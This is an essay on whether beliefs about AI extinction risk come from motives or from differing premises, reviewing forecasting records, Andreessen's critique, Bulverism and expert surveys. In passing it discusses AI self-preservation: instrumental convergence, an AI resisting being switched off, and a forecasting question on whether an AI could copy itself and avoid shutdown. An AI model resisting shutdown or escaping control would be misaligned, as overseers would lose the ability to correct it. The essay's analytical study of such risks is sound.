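Expecting little to change is usually a good policy for technology in general, but it can fail for a particular technology such as AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament on dangers to humanity, and found that individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. They greatly overestimated green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. Forecasters underestimated AI, however. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and experts gave 8.6%.

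These mistakes don't look like denial, because people who worried about AI made them too. Ajeya Cotra, who took the risk seriously, made the best-known forecast of the early 2020s, which centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that was about twenty years too late. Not everybody was wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who followed the field closely, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests of ability, though they expected three leading companies to have $16 billion of revenue and the figure was $30.4 billion. Some worried forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found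 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

Some forecasters still give distant dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work in 2050, assuming it comes this century, and the median superforecaster said 2047. But Oren Etzioni thought nobody could usefully look more than 25 years ahead. Counting from 2026, that limit is 2051, so both dates now fall within it.

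None of this makes extinction likely, because forecasts of test scores and revenue bear mainly on whether people will build superintelligence, and much less on what it would do afterwards. Someone who thinks such a machine would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and who raises her estimate that it will exist by 2040 from 10% to 60%, should raise her estimate of the danger by that date from 0.1% to 0.6%. She might go higher if she also thinks that faster progress leaves less time to make the machines safe. The tournament's results don't help predict what superintelligence would do, because forecasters who were accurate on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now, so expecting ordinary life to continue has been correct in some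 areas.

Someone who dismissed the danger in 2022 because they thought it was decades away has since lost much of that reason, so their confidence should have dropped. If they stayed just as confident but changed their reason, they are harder to defend with any of Krueger's rules. Someone who always thought the machines would be easy to control can be as confident as before, because the date never mattered much to them.

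## The view that belief in the risk is motivated, and what a motive proves

People who reject the argument that AI could end humanity often hear that they are frightened, embarrassed or vain. Some of them reply that believers have at least as much to gain from believing. Someone who has warned about superintelligence for ten years has friends who share the worry, and perhaps a job that depends on it. This person may be doing the most important work in the world if the danger is real, but those years would look wasted if it turned out to be imaginary. Some believers admit to such motives, especially loyalty to their group and the wish to be proved right after taking a public position.

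Another explanation is that belief in the risk comes from a general pessimism that has little to do with AI. The psychologist Tali Sharot finds that people tend to be optimistic about their own future and pessimistic about their country's. People also tend to dislike uncertainty and overvalue what they already have, which biases them against any new technology. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2023, more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Some sceptics think that experts share this mood and are clever enough to build an argument that justifies it, while sincerely believing that the argument came first.

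General pessimism could explain why the public leans towards worry, but it can't easily explain why one AI researcher is worried and a colleague who lives in the same country and reads the same news isn't.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known attack on the believers' motives came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) compared the campaign for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen's Baptists are the people who truly believe AI threatens humanity, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups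 and open-source rivals.

Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed a law that was supposed to do it. Andreessen says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger.

Up to this point, the argument is compatible with the Baptists being sincere and even right. It is a prediction about who will profit from the laws they ask for, so a reader could accept all of it, still expect AI to cause extinction, and conclude that legislators should write the laws carefully. Officials have since accused AI companies of fear-mongering in similar terms.

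But Andreessen also gives three explanations for what the Baptists themselves say. The first is that some of those who build or fund AI want credit for it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The second is that other Baptists earn their living as AI safety experts or ethicists, which in his view makes them bootleggers. The third is that the movement as a whole has become a cult, like earlier groups that expected the world to end and a purified one to follow.

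People do get paid to worry about AI. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research. But by 2024 Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, so an engineer who chose beliefs for the money would do better as an optimist. A philosopher or a campaigner may not have a better-paid job as an optimist available. The belief also often comes before the salary, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for jobs in AI safety. Safety researchers would therefore be more worried than average even if pay had never changed anybody's mind, though a salary could make it harder for them to change their minds later.

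The writer Alan Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he published critical notes on Andreessen's essay. Andreessen had claimed that universities and others pay people to attack AI. Jacobs followed one of the links behind that claim and found a project by researchers already at Stanford, who had reported many benefits along with some concerns. He also noticed that Andreessen promised to consider the arguments on their merits but then mostly called people names.

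Andreessen also argues that nobody can test the prediction of doom, and that AI is computer code, so it isn't alive and can't want anything, any more than a toaster can. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the blog of Point Nine, another venture capital firm, objects to the number of assumptions in his point about AI not being alive. A program doesn't have to be alive to act toward a goal, as a chess program does when it defends its king.

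Disconnect, a technology newsletter, directed the accusation back at Andreessen, noting that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before he began championing AI. His firm also invests in AI companies. If taking a grant from a think tank makes someone a bootlegger, so should owning a stake in a business that regulation might make less profitable.

### The charge that believers started the race

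Andreessen wants AI companies to build faster, but other critics of the believers' motives want those companies to stop. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that nobody has done more to speed up AGI's development than the people who warn about it.

One of Torres's examples is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He helped found the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but he had also invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company four months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a yearly conference on the promise and danger of AGI. After its 2010 meeting, Demis Hassabis followed the investor Peter Thiel home to ask for money, and Thiel put $1.85 million into what became DeepMind. Torres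 compares believers who now offer governments advice to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be captain.

Torres thinks many of these people expected somebody to build AGI eventually and considered themselves unusually rational, so they concluded that they had better build it first. A person could reason this way while being truly afraid, but the conclusion is suspiciously convenient for anyone who already wanted to build AGI.

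Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also have a broader theory about where the goal of AGI came from. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and effective altruism, which aims to find ways to do the most good. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the movements' ideals to twentieth-century eugenics and says that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) restates the theory as saying that the movements offer a choice between utopia and apocalypse, and that the threat of apocalypse makes their members want to build AGI before anyone else does.

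Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, given how loosely the beliefs are connected. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can safely build a system whose applications are "undefined". That objection doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and many of the believers they criticise could agree with it.

The companies may have a simpler reason to talk about AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats such talk largely as marketing, and notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Marketing explains the boasting better than the warnings. A carmaker might hint that its new model is dangerously fast, but wouldn't add that it could kill everyone in the city. Some of the warnings are also older than the products, although the founders may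 have wanted to impress investors. Torres quotes Shane Legg calling AGI the "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, and Sam Altman making a similar statement in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI.

### What the believers reply

Many people who believe in the risk say their wishes push them to doubt it. They like technology and expect that a safe superintelligence would cure diseases and save people they love from an early death. Some say they are strongly tempted to overrate any argument that AI is safe, because accepting it would let them stop objecting and look forward to the results. If so, wishful thinking should make them less worried than the evidence warrants.

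Gebru and Torres's theory partly supports this reply, since a movement full of transhumanists is unlikely to have started from a fear of new technology. But people can have conflicting wishes. A man who has warned his neighbours for ten years that the dam is unsafe doesn't want his house to flood, yet he may feel some satisfaction when the first crack appears.

Believers also point to researchers who turned against their own work. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and Bengio came to question the value of his. Von Neumann's remark was about cases like these, in which remorse might be a way to boast. But if both pride and remorse show that an inventor is vain, nothing an inventor says could count against the theory.

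Andreessen's other advice, to watch what people do, is more useful because it can provide evidence for or against their sincerity. By that standard, Hinton, who resigned, looks more sincere than an executive who warns of extinction and then orders more chips. The test isn't perfect, since Hinton was 75 and had less to lose than a younger researcher would have had.

### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

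Proving that a believer was motivated by vanity, or a sceptic by fear, would not show that either was wrong. In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis invented a character named Ezekiel Bulver to mock the habit of dismissing a view because of its holder's motives. As a boy, Ezekiel hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. Ezekiel decides that he need never refute anybody again, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain how they came to be mistaken.

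Lewis called this Bulverism. He thought people should show that someone is wrong before explaining what led them to the error. If a man says he has a lot of money in the bank, the way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to add up his accounts. His character becomes relevant only if the total is wrong. The blog post *Echoes from Eternity 10. Introducing Ezekiel Bulver by C. S. Lewis* (2020) recommends Lewis's essay for an age of public shaming on social media, where Bulverism is thriving. At the dinner table, it would be Bulverism for the sister to tell her brother that he was in denial, or for him to tell her that she had joined a cult.

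Bulverism is closely related to the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false. Thelot comes close to this fallacy in *The AI Apocalypse*, noting how much the warnings resemble older prophecies and concluding that they matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". An ancient fear can still be about a real danger, as the fear of floods is. The link to eugenics is equally poor evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were leading eugenicists, but the statistical methods they developed for measuring correlation still work.

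### When a bias is a good reason to discount an opinion

A debunking argument only gives a reason to trust a belief less because of how someone formed it, without settling whether the belief is true. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, accepts such arguments in clear cases. In one, from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a music contest for high-school students and are sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man next to you says the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably give his opinion less weight without assuming that Kirsten was better, because you already knew that parents overrate their children.

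Ballantyne describes four ways in which people might decide that an opponent is biased:

1. "I'm right, so they must be wrong, and they are too clever and well informed to be wrong for any other reason." Anyone could use this to dismiss everyone else, including people who know far more than they do. It is Bulver's method.
2. "The evidence is so strong that only a biased person could resist it." This works against the Flat Earth Society. Neither side has evidence that strong about what a superintelligence would do.
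3. "Something about their situation usually distorts people's judgement, and I know of nothing that would correct for it." This is the case against Aksel's father. It would be weaker if he were a professional contest judge with training in how to avoid favouritism.
4. "I've examined myself and I'm not biased, so they must be."

The reasoning about Aksel's father is the most useful in debates about AI, because people can check someone's shares, salary and past statements without first deciding how dangerous AI is. But they should also look for anything that might correct a bias. For instance, Lifland and Kokotajlo publicly grade their own scenario, which partly protects them against the wish to be right. Ballantyne suspects that people seldom look for such protections in their opponents, because they expect to find bias and stop once they have found it.

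### The bias blind spot

Ballantyne's last method fails because people are bad at detecting their own biases. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, including the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students on average rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and that of the average American at 6.75. Stanford students may have some grounds to think they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but remained, at 5.05 against 5.85.

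In a further study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other students there on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. After reading that most people overrate themselves in this way, only 19 of the 79 said an objective measure would rate them lower. Some of the other 60 were presumably right, since about half of any group can be better than its typical member. But if at most 46 of the 91 were better, at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves, and at least 14 of those denied it, even if all 19 who admitted it were among the 33.

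The researchers' last experiment most resembles an argument about AI. Pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly gave one of them a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than the other did. Both students in these pairs had a reason to favour one conclusion, but on average they thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion more than their own (4.30 versus 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 7).

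These samples were small, but the main result has held up. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants again considered themselves less biased than others, by about one standard deviation. They also rated themselves less prone to failings such as procrastination, a smaller gap that Pronin and colleagues had not found. Part of the blind spot may therefore be ordinary self-flattery, and some researchers think another part comes from how people interpret the survey questions.

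Ballantyne compares a person who searches their own mind for bias to a pilot who may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed, so the pilot needs an instrument to detect it, but people have no such instrument for bias. They can try arguing against their own opinion, but Ballantyne cites psychologists who warn that this can backfire, because the harder people try to think of opposing reasons, the more they may convince themselves that they were right.

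Ballantyne concludes that people should hold controversial opinions less confidently, because they can't dismiss nearly as many opponents as they would like. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, an essay popular among believers in the risk, warns that learning about biases may make matters worse by giving people more ways to dismiss any argument they dislike. Believers can use what they have read about motivated reasoning to dismiss any sceptic, and sceptics can do the same to believers with what they have read about cults.

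### Someone's word and someone's argument

A person's motive affects how far their word can be trusted, but not whether their argument is sound. Aksel's father was asking you to take his word. If he had said instead that Kirsten played eleven wrong notes, you could have counted them on a recording, and it wouldn't have mattered whose father he was.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company says that a new system is safe. If she would say this with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it isn't, her statement multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.9/0.3, or 3. A listener who started at 50% should move to 75%. Now suppose she will lose a large bonus if the launch is late, and would therefore say the system is safe with probability 0.8 even if it weren't. Her statement then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the listener should move from 50% to about 53%.

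Her statement now provides almost no evidence of safety, but it would be evidence of danger only if she were more likely to say "It is safe" when the system is dangerous than when it is safe. This can happen if a company seldom mentions safety unless something has gone wrong. Such a company might issue a reassurance with probability 0.2 when the system is safe and 0.6 when it is dangerous. A listener who had put the chance of safety at 50% should then lower it to 25% on hearing the reassurance. But a critic would need evidence of that pattern, and a bonus alone isn't enough.

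Suspecting a motive should also have less effect than proving one. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the engineer has such a bonus, the probability that she would give a false reassurance is 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8. Her statement then multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Statements from several motivated people can add up. Ten engineers with the same bonus would together multiply the odds by about 3.2 if their judgements were independent, slightly more than one engineer with nothing at stake would. In practice they would have talked to each other, so the true figure would be lower.

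The same calculation applies to someone who says "It is dangerous". If a campaigner whose organisation raises money from alarmed donors would say so with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.8 when it is false, the warning should multiply a listener's odds that it is dangerous by 1.125.

People usually find a warning from the engineer with the bonus impressive because she loses by giving it. If she always calls the system either dangerous or safe, the figures above imply that she would call it dangerous with probability 0.2 when it is and 0.1 when it isn't, so her warning only doubles the odds of danger. But if the bonus also makes her very reluctant to raise a false alarm, the 0.1 might fall to 0.01, and her warning would then multiply the odds by 20. Similarly, an AI executive's warning that the technology could end humanity is strong evidence if the executive could only lose by giving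 it, and much weaker evidence if, as the accusation of hype holds, it also attracts investors or keeps out competitors.

These numbers don't apply to an argument the listener can check. The claim that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on is equally strong whether it comes from a paid campaigner or a retired schoolteacher. Likewise, how frightened the brother was when he thought of the off switch has no effect on whether it will work.

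Most real arguments contain some testimony, though, because they rely on facts that the listener can't check. Speakers with a motive can also leave things out. Ballantyne notes that a juror may discount a lawyer's expert witnesses without doubting their honesty, because the lawyer chose witnesses who favour her side. AI companies and campaign groups choose their speakers too. A motive is therefore a good reason to ask what the other side would add, and the motive matters most to listeners who can't follow the argument and have to take much of it on trust.

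Discounting for motive on only one side can produce almost any conclusion. For example, a listener starts at 50% and hears one person say that AI is safe and another say that it is dangerous. Each speaker has a motive strong enough to reduce the multiplier from 3 to 1.125. If the listener discounts both statements, they cancel and the estimate stays at 50%. If the listener notices only the reassuring speaker's motive, the odds of danger are multiplied by 3 and divided by 1.125, which raises the estimate to 73%. Noticing only the worried speaker's motive lowers it to 27%.

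## Whether experts disagree because of motives or because of premises

Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people exaggerate the danger of superintelligence and can manage it by developing AI gradually. Roman Yampolskiy told Fridman that guaranteeing permanent control of a superintelligence is as hopeless as building a perpetual-motion machine. LeCun has spent his career building AI and Yampolskiy has spent much of his warning about it, so each could accuse the other of having a motive for his view.

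But their arguments also start from different claims, although both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI's abilities to grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to restrain bad ones. Yampolskiy expects the systems to keep improving and to modify themselves, and points out that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

### What podcast guests disagree about

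Koçak and colleagues use this pair as an example in the September 2026 version of their study. They collected almost every episode of Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026 and used language models to summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI. Two models then separately split each summary into conclusions and premises, sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values, and added unstated premises that the guest seemed to rely on. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196.

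Koçak and colleagues used models to identify 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82.0% of these pairs as contradictory, compared with 36.9% for arguments about jobs and 25.7% for arguments about human relationships. People who argue about extinction therefore mostly contradict each other. The other 18% of pairs are compatible, just as someone can believe both that superintelligence is a century away and that it would be uncontrollable.

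For each contradictory pair, the models identified the root disagreements, which are those that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others. If speakers were equally likely to disagree about any premise, each type of premise would make up the same share of root disagreements as it does of all premises.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
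| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and much less about what is desirable. The remaining disagreements were about definitions. This counts against the idea that sceptics care less about humanity's survival, or that believers simply dislike technology.

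It is much weaker evidence about motives, which Koçak and colleagues didn't study. They note that the reasons people give may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions. A motive can also shape which premises a person looks for, and forecasts would suit a motivated speaker because nobody can check them yet. Honest speakers would also disagree about forecasts, where the evidence is thinnest.

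The method was also very likely to find a difference in premises. The models treated each speaker's argument as coherent and filled in whatever was missing. If a guest had jumped to a conclusion out of fear, the models would have added a premise to make the conclusion follow. They found at least one conflicting claim in 7,477 of the 7,526 contradictory pairs.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to make people who disagree about AI risk answer each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism.

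Over eight weeks the sceptics and the worried participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, and the worried group's was 25%. At the end the estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to give the risk more attention after GPT-4 came out.

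A gap between 0.10% and 25% is very hard to close. To move from the lower estimate to the higher one, a sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. Participants who already knew the main arguments also had no reason to change their estimates on hearing them again.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Misunderstanding didn't explain it well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Learning how the project's questions had turned out by 2030 wouldn't close most of the gap either. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by then that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about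 21.5.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the chance of one once the AI exists is roughly 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12%/0.90) and 23% for the worried group (20%/0.88), so nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after such AI exists.

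The worried group and the sceptics differed widely on how long AI would take to become far more capable than humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, though, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of AI causing extinction, halving the population or making people's lives very bad, compared with 40% for the median worried participant.

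The two groups based these forecasts on different premises. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of an AI doing something dangerous.

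These sceptics seem able to think about the subject. They gave a 90% chance that machines would outdo humans, which someone protecting their pride would be unlikely to do, and some said that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was high. A critic could still reply that disaster is easier to contemplate in 2450 than in 2045. The worried participants had social reasons to stay worried, because people who fund or support work on the risk had recommended them, yet their median estimate fell.

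Rosenberg and colleagues say the lack of convergence leaves open how much these beliefs rest on explicit arguments, on worldviews that are hard to put into words, or on other factors such as motivated reasoning. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence.

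Small changes of mind are also normal when scholars with opposing theories work together. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had done so said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The AI project recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so large changes were even less likely.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

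Other sceptics may never have properly encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the term for the idea behind the claim that an AI would resist being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well.

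The better people knew the term, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was -0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field also found that 41% of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

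Causation could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Pooling different professions could produce the correlation too. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship in AI safety. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. They may also have scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, since the term is basic in their field. If so, a rough calculation shows that those two differences alone would give a correlation of about -0.23, even if knowing the term changed no one's opinion.

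The replies may also be unrepresentative. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and Field warns that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

Field also ran a small experiment that randomly assigned participants one of four passages, so they did not choose what they read. One passage was by Stuart Russell, two were other warnings about technology, and the last was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of what someone would think after studying the subject for a month. Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics remained sceptical after spending weeks on it.

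People who attribute the disagreement to motives could say that frightened people avoid the reading, or that believers pick up the vocabulary from friends whose approval they want. Field's figures on employment are mixed evidence for this kind of explanation. People in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), as one might expect if their salaries influenced them. But they agreed less that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), even though companies would have most reason to make that complaint. Only about 16% of the sample worked in industry, so either difference could be due to chance.

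### What researchers mention without a prompt

When Field asked experts directly about catastrophe, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about it. Researchers appear far less worried in a much larger survey by University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 AI researchers, collected in June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words.

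Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. More people mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports sorting the answers by hand and concludes that researchers' worries are much more immediate than talk of extinction suggests. But Karanam adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because others worried about controlling advanced AI. A further 4.0% mentioned alignment or control, 2.0% advanced AI, 1.6% safety in general and 1.0% humans losing the power to make decisions. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of answers, since some answers may fall into more than one.

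An open question of this kind measures which worry comes first, while a direct question measures how likely people think an outcome is. The results can differ and both be correct. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and see misinformation every day. If each names misinformation as their main worry, nobody in a survey like the London one would name extinction, but the median answer to a direct question would be 5%.

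O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction, because doing so assumes they have a special ability to predict the future and allows only one way of describing the danger. It may also prompt people to give a number for something they had never considered. An open question, by contrast, can miss concern about extinction, because people who take it seriously have room to mention only one thing. Neither kind of question measures how many people privately fear extinction but avoid thinking about it.

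In the London answers, worry was related to a premise, whether AGI is inevitable. About half of the researchers agreed that it was. Roughly 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). This fits the idea that people worry about machines they expect to be built. But researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the same premise can lead some people to worry and others to want faster development.

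According to Karanam, about the same proportion of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and hardly any of them named damage to the environment. Their jobs may have influenced these opinions, though people with such opinions may also be more willing to join a company. Fewer than a quarter of respondents worked outside universities, so only about 30 of them would have named existential risk, and the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups in how often they named it.

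### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

People who work at an AI company have a strong interest in believing that AI will improve quickly. For *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026 about what they expect from AI. 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030.

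Anthropic's employees and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten employees expected it to be able to by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. The article argues that if employees' access to better models explained the gap, they should also have rated AI's present abilities higher.

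That argument is weaker than it looks, because people who have watched AI improve quickly may expect more progress than others do, even if both groups agree on what it can do now. The staff also had more experience of AI saving time. Among those using AI at work, 59% of the staff said that a suitable task took a quarter of the usual time or less, against 26% of the public. The results also made the public look more decided than it was. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, 12 to 21% of the public chose "don't know" on each question and were left out of the results, while staff had no such option.

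Anthropic's employees also own shares or hope to, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for jobs there. Any of these explanations could account for the gap. Experts outside Anthropic also differ from the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. But many of those experts' careers also depend on AI.

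Another result from the survey better supports the view that people disagree because of their premises. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was very similar among employees and members of the public. The two groups seem to reason alike from one belief to the other, despite their different interests. But Sacher and colleagues asked about work and the economy, so nobody yet knows whether the same would hold for beliefs about extinction.

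### What would count against a motive

All of these results are compatible with motives causing the disagreement, since motives could determine which premises people believe. A sceptic might choose a distant date because it is comforting, and an Anthropic employee might expect fast progress because it would make them rich. But if this explanation would fit any premises, learning which ones people hold can't support it.

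A better test would compare people's forecasts before and after their interests change, while the evidence stays the same. Suppose an AI company's shares become worthless after a lawsuit unrelated to its technology. If the staff had expected rapid progress because they wanted to get rich, they should now expect slower progress. If their forecasts were the same a year later, money probably wasn't the main reason for them, although habit might also explain the lack of change.

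Evidence that changes minds equally, whatever people want to believe, would also count against a strong motivational account. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations with an AI that offered evidence tailored to each person's conspiracy beliefs reduced those beliefs substantially and durably. Psychologists have often explained conspiracy theories by saying that believers want them to be true. That desire may still have helped people adopt the theories, but it didn't stop them from responding to evidence.

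Experts could also write down in advance how much a future event should change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and says that a discovery with a 20% chance of happening would raise this to 3.37%. If the discovery doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to 0.41%. In their matching example, a worried person who starts at 25% would drop to 6.2% after good news that also has a 20% chance of happening, and rise to 29.7% without it.

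If most people then changed their estimates by about as much as they had promised, it would be hard to argue that they were protecting a conclusion. Motivated reasoning would seem more likely if sceptics kept deciding that the bad news they had named didn't matter after all, or if worried people did the same with good news. Any one person might have an honest reason, such as having learned something else in the meantime. But honest reasons should sometimes lead people to change their estimates by more than they had promised, not always by less.

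## What happens when newcomers meet the arguments

Experts who have already estimated the risk seldom change their estimates much, so they reveal little about how people react when they first hear the argument. Newcomers are a better test of the motivational views. If people reject the argument to protect themselves from fear or embarrassment, newcomers should resist it, and resist it more when the message is more frightening or the speaker is less respectable.

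### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

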